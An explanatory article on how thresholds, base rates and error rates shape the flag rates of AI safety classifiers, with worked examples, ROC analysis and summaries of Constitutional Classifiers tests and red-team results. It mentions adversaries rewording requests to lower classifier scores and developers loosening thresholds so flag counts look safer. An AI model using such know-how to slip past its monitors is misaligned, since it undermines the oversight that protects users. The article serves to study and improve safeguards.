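# How classifier thresholds and base rates shape AI safety flag rates

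## What a flag rate is and how a safety classifier produces one

Companies that offer AI chatbots run automated checks on what people type and what the chatbot answers. One such check, a safety classifier, is a program that scores an item (a request, a reply or a whole conversation) by how likely it is to fall in a harmful category, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The classifier flags the item if its score reaches a preset threshold. The flag rate is the share of all scored items that the classifier flags. Developers quote it mainly to show how often a safeguard gets in users' way. A falling flag rate can result from a change in the traffic or in the classifier, so it doesn't by itself show that people are attempting less harm.

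### From a conversation to a flag

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to look for weaknesses in a company's network. A classifier scores the request. The classifier may itself be a language model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation during the conversation. The classifier may also be a much smaller model, such as the probes that Google DeepMind uses (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe takes as input the chatbot's internal activations, which are the numbers the chatbot computes while it processes the prompt. Because the chatbot computes these anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation.

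The system turns the probe's output into a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with the threshold. If the network request scores 0.70, the system flags it at a threshold of 0.60 but lets the same request through at 0.80. The score is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the items scoring 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. The threshold works even without calibration, because the comparison uses only the order of the scores.

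A classifier can score one conversation many times. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that scores the prompt, then keeps scoring as the chatbot writes its reply, one batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. The flag rate therefore depends on whether a company counts flagged requests, flagged replies or flagged conversations.

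After a flag, the system may refuse the request, cut off the reply, or add instructions that steer the chatbot's answer. It may also use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Flags can also accumulate against an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical deployment in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, and a human reviews the worst incidents. Sometimes a flag is only logged, as in a shadow deployment, where the classifier runs on real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in one such deployment.

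In a cascade, a flag may only trigger a further check. Cunningham and colleagues put one classifier in front of another that uses more compute, and the first escalates about 10% of traffic to the second. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Either number could be taken for the system's flag rate, though they differ by a factor of 100. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a single probe. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, the system flags those above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest.

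The rate also excludes anything the classifier never scored. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and the setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging. Their roughly 133 million exchanges are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of any flag rate.

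### The error rates

An invented month of traffic shows how the basic quantities relate. Of 1,000 conversations, 20 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence**, or base rate (*p*), is the share of all conversations that truly are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- **Recall** (*t*) is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Other names are sensitivity and true-positive rate. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate.
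- **False-positive rate** (*f*) is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags: 49 of 980, or 5%. One minus this rate is the specificity.
- **Flag rate** (*q*) is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags: 65 of 1,000, or 6.5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that truly are harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The false-positive rate and precision both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them. This classifier flags only one in twenty harmless conversations, yet three of every four flags are false because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. For the same reason, the flag rate is more than three times the prevalence of harmful conversations.

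A company that only counts flags can fill in only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the rows above it, somebody has to read and label conversations, and the labels depend on a definition of harm. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. Counting low-risk dual use as harmful would raise the prevalence and change recall, the false-positive rate and precision, but it would not change the flag rate.

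### Who sets the threshold

The developer sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm but also stops more innocent users. Each threshold yields one pair of recall and false-positive rate, called the operating point, and the ROC curve plots a classifier's pairs across all thresholds.

For cyber misuse, Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions, which resemble attacks, 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This difference is reasonable because there is far more ordinary traffic than attack traffic. If all the harmless conversations in the table were ordinary traffic, one point of false alarms would mean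 about ten users wrongly stopped, while ten points of missed attacks would mean two attacks missed.

Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get past. It accepted that this would frustrate users. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin. Flag rates are not comparable between a system with a wide margin and one tuned to avoid flagging ordinary users, even if both guard against the same misuse.

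Many developers instead fix a budget of false alarms and accept whatever recall results. Cunningham and colleagues set such a budget at 0.1% of WildChat. (They call this "calibrating" the threshold, which is unrelated to whether the scores are calibrated.) A budget holds only for the traffic on which the developer set it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) covers five monitors, each with a threshold that flags 1% of 10,000 presumably harmless opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a similarly filtered pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS pool flagged only 0.2 to 0.5% of the WildChat pool. A change in the mix of harmless traffic alone can therefore double or triple the flag rate.

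Thresholds also affect computing costs and staff time. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first threshold determines how much traffic the expensive classifier has to process. The two-stage design, together with newer models and other engineering savings, cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with running one large classifier on everything. When people review the flags, their workload depends on precision. At 25% precision, a reviewer reads four flagged conversations, on average, to find one that is harmful.

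No threshold can make up for an uninformative score, however. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends a single threshold because it is simple, effective and adds almost no overhead, but warns that "the monitor is only as good as its signal". If harmful and harmless conversations get similar scores, moving the threshold changes how many of both the system flags but does little to separate them.

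### The flag rate as a safety performance indicator

Safety engineers track numbers called safety performance indicators after a system goes into service, to check whether it is still as safe as its makers argued. The practice is well established in aviation, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires it. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity compared with a limit to test a specific claim in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. If the quantity crosses the limit, the claim is false and the argument needs repair. Without a limit or a claim, the number is just a performance figure. The paper gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of what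 it should detect. Whether that is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a third element, the exposure over which events are counted. Their aviation example allows at most one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations.

Clymer and colleagues show where a flag rate might fit in a safety case for AI. Their top claim is that an assistant with safeguards does not pose risk above a set level. A supporting claim is that the safeguards stay in place and remain effective throughout deployment. A developer could tie a flag rate to that supporting claim by promising, for example, to investigate whenever the weekly rate leaves a set range.

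The flag rate is appealing because it needs neither labels nor people testing the safeguards. The classifier already runs, so counting its flags takes almost no extra work, and the count updates continuously and covers all scored traffic instead of a sample. Measuring errors directly requires labels. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work with a program that detects traffic cones at road works. Tests before deployment put its recall at 95.66%, with 2,334 cones found and 106 missed. In operation, a monitor computes the share of nearby cones the program has missed in each video frame, and records a violation when the share is too high. The monitor can do this because the vehicle drives in a simulator, which holds the position of every cone. No chatbot company has a corresponding record of which conversations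 are harmful. Clymer and colleagues get their continuing signal from a red team, people who keep looking for ways around the safeguards, which takes skilled labour for as long as the model is on offer.

There is also demand for such numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a profile from the US standards agency NIST call for monitoring after deployment. But NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. The flag rate is an obvious candidate to fill this gap because every classifier produces one as a by-product.

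But an indicator can look fine while the claim behind it is false, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues stress in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). They also cite two UL 4600 requirements that are important for flag rates. Engineers must link indicator data to the configuration that produced them, and must consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. A series of flag rates fails the first requirement if it doesn't give the classifier's version and threshold beside each figure.

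Denney and Pai describe practical drift, a hazard in which operators gradually loosen safeguards to improve performance and, because no accident follows, assume the system is as safe as before. Flag rates make this problem worse, because raising the threshold to inconvenience fewer users loosens the safeguard but also lowers the flag rate, which makes the system look safer than before.

A flag rate can serve as either of two kinds of indicator. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) separates key risk indicators, which track the danger itself (growing use of language models for cybercrime, for instance), from key control indicators, which track whether the countermeasures are strong enough. A fall in the flag rate is reassuring if the rate is used as a risk indicator, but may be a reason for alarm if it is used as a control indicator.

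Suppose the next 1,000 conversations produce about 57 flags instead of 65. Perhaps half the harmful users have left, and the classifier catches eight of ten harmful conversations and raises the usual 49 or so false alarms. Perhaps there are still 20 harmful conversations, but users have found wording that lowers their scores, so the classifier catches eight and misses twelve, three times as many as before. Or perhaps the developer has installed a better version that still catches 16 but raises 41 false alarms instead of 49, in which case just as much harm gets through and fewer innocent users run into the safeguard. A higher threshold usually reduces both detection and false alarms, but you can't tell from the flag count how much each has fallen.

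## Theory: how prevalence and threshold combine in one number

### The flag-rate equation

Every flag lands on either a harmful conversation or a harmless one, so the flag rate is a sum of two parts. The harmful conversations that the classifier flags make up a share *p* · *t* of the traffic, and the harmless ones that it flags make up (1 − *p*) · *f*. Therefore

*q* = *p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

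For the invented month of 1,000 conversations, this gives 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%. The same formula works for any two-class classifier. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) calls the result the predicted positive rate.

Real services are larger and harm on them is usually rarer, so this example uses a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a month, of which 10,000 are harmful (*p* = 0.1%). Settings A and B use the same classifier, but B has the higher threshold. C is a better classifier.

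| | Harmful | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | All flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 108,900 | 1,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 70% | 0.2% | 7,000 | 19,980 | 26,980 | 3,000 |
| B, harm doubled | 20,000 | 70% | 0.2% | 14,000 | 19,960 | 33,960 | 6,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 19,490 | 500 |

Moving from A to B cuts flags by 75%, even though the number of people attempting harm stays the same and three times as many harmful conversations get past the classifier. If harm then doubles, flags rise only to 33,960, still 69% below where they started. An outsider who saw only the monthly totals would see that drop, but not that attempts had doubled and misses had risen sixfold.

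The trouble is that one equation can't fix three unknowns. All of the following months produce 26,980 flags:

| Harmful conversations | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.270% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 0.200% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 35% | 0.200% | 13,000 |
| 26,980 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.172% | 90,000 |

The flag count puts an upper limit on how much harm the classifier caught, since true flags can't outnumber all flags, but it puts no useful limit on how much harm the classifier missed. Solving the equation for *p* requires trustworthy values for *t* and *f*, which can't be worked out from the count alone.

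AI-text detectors have the same problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram, one of the two detectors it covers, flagged about 15% of unmodified abstracts of papers from 2023 to 2025. Some of those flags were presumably false alarms on human prose, and others were correct, because some researchers had used AI without saying so. Nobody knows how many there were of each, so the 15% is neither a false-positive rate nor a measure of AI use.

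### When harm is much rarer than false alarms

Rearranging the equation makes the role of prevalence easier to see:

*q* = *f* + *p* · (*t* − *f*)

The flag rate rises in a straight line with prevalence, from *f* when no conversations are harmful to *t* when all of them are. When *p* is tiny, the flag rate is close to *f*. Under A, a month with no harmful conversations would still produce 100,000 flags. The 10,000 harmful conversations add only 8,900 more.

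The approximation *q* ≈ *f* holds when *p* · *t* is much smaller than *f*, so prevalence only has to be small relative to the false-positive rate. Classifier C runs on the same traffic as A, but its false-positive rate is a tenth as high. About half of C's flags are true, so the approximation fails for C.

Precision roughly measures how strongly the flag rate responds to changes in harm. If harm rises by a given percentage, flags rise by that percentage times *p*(*t* − *f*)/*q*, a factor almost exactly equal to the precision *pt*/*q* when harm is rare. This holds for large changes too, because the equation is linear in *p*. Doubling the harm raises the flag count by 8% under A, 26% under B and 49% under C, which equals the precision in each case to the nearest percent.

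An 8% rise in flags would be easy to detect if nothing else changed. Doubling the harm adds 8,900 flags to a count of 108,900, while chance alone shifts that count by only about 330 either way, assuming that flags occur independently. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.09% adds about as many flags as doubling the harm. Changes in ordinary traffic can easily shift the false-positive rate by more than that, as the difference between the WildChat and LMSYS pools showed.

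For the rarest harms, the flag count wouldn't reveal even a doubling in attempts, even if the false-positive rate stayed constant. Suppose ten of the 10 million conversations concern biological weapons, and a classifier for that category has A's error rates. It would produce nine true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Doubling the attempts would add only nine flags, far fewer than the chance variation of around 316.

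### The base-rate fallacy and its history in computer security

People tend to judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare the condition it tests for is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because testing 10,000 people produces about 100 false positives and one true positive.

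Axelsson applied the point to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. In the article's hypothetical example, a small installation with a few dozen users writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, a prevalence of 0.002%.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. The security officer then gets about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, so 66% of alarms are genuine. If recall drops to 70%, 58% of alarms are still genuine. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day against two real ones at most, and only about 2% of alarms are genuine. At that rate, Axelsson thought, nobody would care when the alarm went off. What such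 a system can do therefore depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises attacks.

At one false alarm per 1,000 events, a day with two intrusions produces about 102 alarms and a day with four produces about 104, so an officer would learn almost nothing from the daily total about whether attacks were increasing.

Axelsson acknowledges that the required rate of one in 100,000 rests on guesses. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, and took the estimate of how many false alarms a person will tolerate from power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Several real, published detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the requirement in tests that might not carry over to live networks. The dependence on prevalence follows from the arithmetic and would hold even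 if the guesses were wrong.

The same fallacy can make a poor detector look reassuring. Axelsson finds that the chance that an event without an alarm is harmless is close to 100%, almost regardless of how good the detector is. In the chatbot example, 99.97% of the conversations that B lets through are harmless, but the figure would be 99.9% for a classifier that never flagged anything.

### The ROC curve

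A flag rate depends on both the traffic and the classifier, so it helps to have a description of the classifier alone. Engineers developed one for radio signals in the 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer should decide, after watching a fluctuating voltage for a fixed time, whether it is only noise or also contains a signal. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Psychologists soon extended the work to human hearing and other senses.

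Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains the idea with the example of a walker on a foggy night trying to tell whether somebody is approaching. Footsteps, a smell of perfume and a vague outline combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies, so it can sometimes be higher on an empty street than on an occupied one. The walker concludes that somebody is there if the number passes a threshold.

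A safety classifier fits this description closely, with its score as the strength of evidence and its threshold as the level. A chart of scores might show one hump for harmless conversations and another, further to the right, for harmful ones. Recall is the share of the harmful hump at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of the harmless hump at or above it.

When the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. As the threshold falls, both rise, reaching 100% when the classifier flags everything. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. A good classifier's curve rises steeply near the left edge, because it catches most harmful conversations before it starts flagging many harmless ones. A useless classifier's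 curve follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

In Landy's account, the theory's main achievement is to separate discriminability from bias, which are mixed together in a simple tally of "yes" answers. Discriminability is how well the observer can tell signal from noise, and it determines which curve applies. The point on that curve depends on bias, the observer's readiness to say "yes". If the humps are bell curves of equal width, discriminability can be measured by a single number, *d′* ("d prime"), which is the distance between the two averages divided by the common standard deviation. It can be calculated from one operating point as *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A has a *d′* of 3.6, B of 3.4 and C of 4.7. A and B are two thresholds on one classifier, so they would have exactly the same *d′* if the scores followed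 bell curves of equal width. Their values differ slightly, so the scores must have a somewhat different shape, but C is plainly on another curve.

When the shape is unknown, analysts often use the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An area of 1 means a perfect ranking, but good decisions also require a suitable cutoff. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful messages from harmless ones, but it recommended action on only 86% of the harmful ones. A lower cutoff on the same scores would have caught the remaining harmful messages in that test set without any false alarms.

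Flag rates can be drawn on the same chart. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe straight lines that join all the points with equal flag rates. Solving the flag-rate equation for recall gives such a line:

*t* = *q*/*p* − ((1 − *p*)/*p*) · *f*

With 10,000 harmful conversations in 10 million, the line has a slope of −999, which makes it almost vertical. Along the line for 26,980 flags, recall rises from 0 to 100% while the false-positive rate falls only from 0.27% to 0.17%. Even a company that knew its prevalence exactly couldn't work out its recall from the flag count unless it also knew its false-positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

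### Why precision falls while the ROC curve stays put

Recall is a share of harmful conversations only, and the false-positive rate is a share of harmless ones only. Adding a million more harmless conversations of the usual kinds therefore changes neither, and the ROC curve stays where it is. Precision compares flags from both groups, so it depends on how large each group is. The simplest way to write this uses odds, the number of true flags per false flag:

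true flags / false flags = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*t* / *f*)

The ratio *t*/*f* is 90 for A, 350 for B and 950 for C. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so for every 999 false flags, A produces 90 true ones and C produces 950.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike the ROC curve, it falls as harm becomes rarer. The next table holds each setting's error rates fixed and varies only the prevalence. Each cell gives the flag rate, then the precision.

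| Prevalence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.90% / 91% | 7.18% / 97% | 9.59% / 99% |
| 1% | 1.89% / 48% | 0.90% / 78% | 1.05% / 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% / 8% | 0.27% / 26% | 0.19% / 49% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% / 0.9% | 0.21% / 3% | 0.11% / 9% |

At 10% prevalence, nearly all flags are correct, and the flag rate depends largely on how much harm there is. At 0.01%, each classifier's flag rate is close to its false-positive rate. In A's column, a tenfold drop in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the flag rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

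Security researchers have had to relearn this lesson since Axelsson wrote. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, whose ROC curve looks excellent. With 100 harmless items for each attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The paper reviewed 30 studies from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures at least in part. It recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that these also mislead if the test set contains a larger share of attacks than real traffic does.

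On Tuzhykov's test set, which was about half harmful, 96% of the service's flags for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same measured error rates would give a precision of about 18%, though it could be as low as 8% because the sample was small. The service raised no false alarms for payment fraud on the English test messages, but that sample was so small that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. Precision at 1% prevalence could then be under 20%.

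Prevalence affects every classifier's precision, but not which of two classifiers is more precise. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared thirteen tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were fabricated, the best tool would reach a precision of about 16%, while fewer than one in 35 flags from the most aggressive tool would be correct. Varying the assumed prevalence between 1% and 5% left the order essentially the same, because *p* cancels when one tool's odds are divided by another's, so the order depends on *t*/*f*. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-generated images, found that at 1% prevalence one detector would have a precision of 57% and an ensemble only 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

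All this assumes that the mix of conversations within the harmful and harmless groups stays the same as their numbers change. Recall and the false-positive rate are averages over many kinds of conversation, so if the mix within either group shifts, the ROC curve does too. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main collection, which mostly dated from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of genuine references from 2024 and 2025. Axelsson noted a similar problem with recall, which fell sharply in a large US military-funded evaluation when intrusion detectors faced attacks they hadn't seen before. An increase in unfamiliar kinds of harm may therefore add even fewer flags than the example suggests. Under B, if the classifier caught only 10% of the extra 10,000 harmful conversations, they would add about 1,000 flags instead of 7,000.

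### Three ways a developer can lower the flag rate

**Raising the threshold** moves the operating point down and to the left along the same ROC curve, as from A to B. Recall and the false-positive rate fall further when more scores lie between the old threshold and the new one, so even a small increase can have a large effect where scores are clustered. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged about 15% of original abstracts at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, so few of those abstracts can have scored in that range.

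Developers tend to drift toward higher thresholds because false alarms generate complaints, while missed harm often goes unnoticed. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes how security vendors and their customers cannot measure recall, so they compete to improve precision. They can do this simply by requiring more confidence before raising an alarm, but this competition may leave the systems they protect at greater risk. From A to B, precision rises from 8% to 26%, but the number of misses triples.

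A developer can also decide how many flags it wants and set the threshold to produce that number. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analyse this method, which sets the threshold to flag a chosen share of a batch of items. Reviewers who have time for 27,000 conversations a month might ask for that many flags. If the developer resets the threshold every month to meet the quota, the flag rate stays constant even when the amount of harm changes.

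**Recalibration with a fixed cutoff.** Developers sometimes rescale a classifier's scores so that they work better as probabilities. A common method, temperature scaling, converts each score to log odds, divides it by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back. This preserves the order of the items and therefore the ROC curve. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied the method to language models used as content moderators, which were heavily overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and rescaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing the moderators' decisions.

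The decisions stay the same if the moderator picks the more likely of two labels, which amounts to a cutoff of 0.5, or if the developer converts the cutoff along with the scores. But suppose a system flags everything that scores 0.80 or more, and the developer applies a temperature of 2.7 without changing that cutoff. A conversation that used to score 0.95 now scores 0.75 and passes. To reach 0.80 on the new scale, a conversation needs an old score of about 0.98. The developer has in effect raised the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.98, even though the stated cutoff is still 0.80. With a cutoff below 0.5, the same rescaling would increase the number of flags, because it raises scores below 0.5 towards 0.5.

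*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that temperature scaling improves calibration on average but gives no guarantee about the false-positive rate at any particular threshold. The paper also found that language models asked to classify without examples gave only a handful of distinct scores. Moving the threshold therefore changes the flag count only when it crosses one of those scores, and then every item with that score gains or loses its flag at once.

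Retraining or replacing the classifier changes its ROC curve. C catches more harm than A or B and raises fewer false alarms. No threshold on the old classifier could do both, because lowering the threshold to catch more harm never reduces false alarms. So if tests on comparable data show recall rising while the false-positive rate drops, the classifier must have become better at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones. If both rates fall, a threshold change alone may explain it, but so could a new version.

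The flag count provides no such test. Replacing A with C cuts flags by 82% and halves the number of misses, while replacing A with B cuts flags by 75% and triples misses. An outsider who reads that flags have fallen by about four fifths can't tell which happened. A new version usually needs a new threshold as well, because its scores may not mean the same thing as the old ones. One release can therefore move the system to a different curve and to a stricter or laxer point on it.

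### Choosing the best threshold

A falling flag rate isn't evidence that the developer has done anything wrong, because a higher threshold is sometimes the right choice. Decision theory gives a rule for when to raise it.

Suppose the developer raises the threshold slightly, so that recall drops by Δ*t* and the false-positive rate by Δ*f*. For each conversation in the traffic, the change adds *p* · Δ*t* misses and removes (1 − *p*) · Δ*f* false alarms. It pays as long as the false alarms it removes cost more than the misses it adds. At the best threshold the two are equal, and the slope of the ROC curve, Δ*t*/Δ*f*, is then

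slope = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues find this point by sliding a straight line with that slope from the top left corner of the chart until it touches the curve. Landy derives an equivalent rule for human observers. A typical ROC curve is steepest at its left end, where thresholds are strict. Rare harm makes the first factor large, which favors a strict threshold, while more serious misses make the second factor small, which favors a lax one. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but must not miss one. The evidence Landy reviews suggests that people choose poor criteria when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

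In the example, moving from A to B removes 79,920 false alarms and adds 2,000 misses, or about 40 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. B is therefore the better setting if a miss does less harm than about 40 false alarms, and A is better if it does more. Classifier C is better than both however the two kinds of error are weighted, since it makes fewer of each.

If a developer using A decides that a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, it should switch to B. Flags then drop by 75% even though the traffic hasn't changed. The switch is sound given how the developer weighs the two errors, but the flag figures from before and after it don't measure the same thing.

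Under this rule, the developer also changes the threshold when the amount of harm changes, which distorts the series further. If harm doubles to 20,000 conversations, the break-even point falls from 40 to 20, because twice as many harmful conversations now score between the two thresholds. With a miss still worth 30 false alarms, the developer should go back to A. The flag count then more than quadruples, from 26,980 to 117,800, although harm has only doubled.

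In the reverse case, harm falls by half and the developer correctly returns to B. Flags drop by 77%, but misses rise from 2,000 to 3,000 even though there are half as many attempts.

The rule is simpler to apply when scores are calibrated, meaning that each score is the probability of harm. The developer should then flag a conversation whenever that probability times the loss from a miss exceeds the probability of no harm times the loss from a false alarm. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 1/31, or about 3%. Prevalence isn't in this formula, but it still affects the scores. When harm becomes more common, the same suspicious wording is more likely to be a real attempt, so the developer has to recalibrate the scores upwards to keep them accurate. The cutoff should stay at 3%, and more conversations will cross it.

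The rule treats all misses as equally harmful, which is a strong simplification when one category covers both a clumsy phishing email and working ransomware. It also needs a value for *p*, which the flag rate doesn't provide. A developer that changes the threshold because the flag rate fell may be reacting to the effect of its own last adjustment. Scoring the same conversations at both settings would show how much of the fall that adjustment caused.

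## Controlled tests: error rates measured on labelled data

A flag count mixes recall and the false-positive rate, but a controlled test can measure them separately. Before deploying a classifier, the developer collects conversations, labels each one as harmful or harmless, and runs the classifier on them. The more closely the test conversations resemble real traffic, the more the results reveal about it.

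### From labelled sets to a threshold

Developers usually build the harmful and harmless sets separately. Recall comes from the first and the false-positive rate from the second. The developer then tries many thresholds, a procedure called a sweep, and picks one. An invented example has 1,000 harmful conversations and 100,000 harmless ones:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
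|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 960 | 2,000 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 500 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 780 | 100 | 78% | 0.1% |

A developer who will accept a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% would choose a threshold of 0.9, with a recall of 78%. The harmless set has to be large because false alarms are rare at strict thresholds. A count of 100 false alarms gives the rate to within about 20% either way. With only 10,000 harmless conversations, the developer would expect ten false alarms, and a count of ten is consistent with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%.

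Real systems often have several thresholds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two Anthropic classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the chatbot's reply. They tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards) within three limits on false alarms. The pair could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, refuse at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, and add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. The same classifiers could have had higher recall with looser limits, so a recall figure means little without the limits.

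### Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Language models write training examples for each entry, which gives the developer a large amount of labelled data.

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype classifier to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prioritised catching attacks over convenience, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None submitted a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

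An improved version for the same weapons categories refused about 1.74% of production traffic, one twenty-fifth of the prototype's rate. On a random tenth of the red team's prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training, 0.5% against the prototype, and fewer still against the improved version. Flags and misses both fell, so the improved version must have separated these prompts from ordinary traffic better than the prototype did. However, the comparison somewhat favours the improved version, because the red team designed its prompts to beat the prototype and never got to attack the improved one.

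The best-known results come from another version, which covered only chemical weapons. Its harmful test set contained 5,681 jailbreak prompts, all using techniques that the developers had kept out of the training data. According to Anthropic's February 2025 post on the study, the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error on the 4.4% figure would be only about half a percentage point either way, but they were all variations on ten questions, so they amount to far fewer than 5,681 independent tests.

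The success rate also describes the whole system. An attack fails if the classifier flags it, the chatbot refuses, or the answer contains too little harmful detail, so subtracting 4.4% from 100% does not give the classifier's recall.

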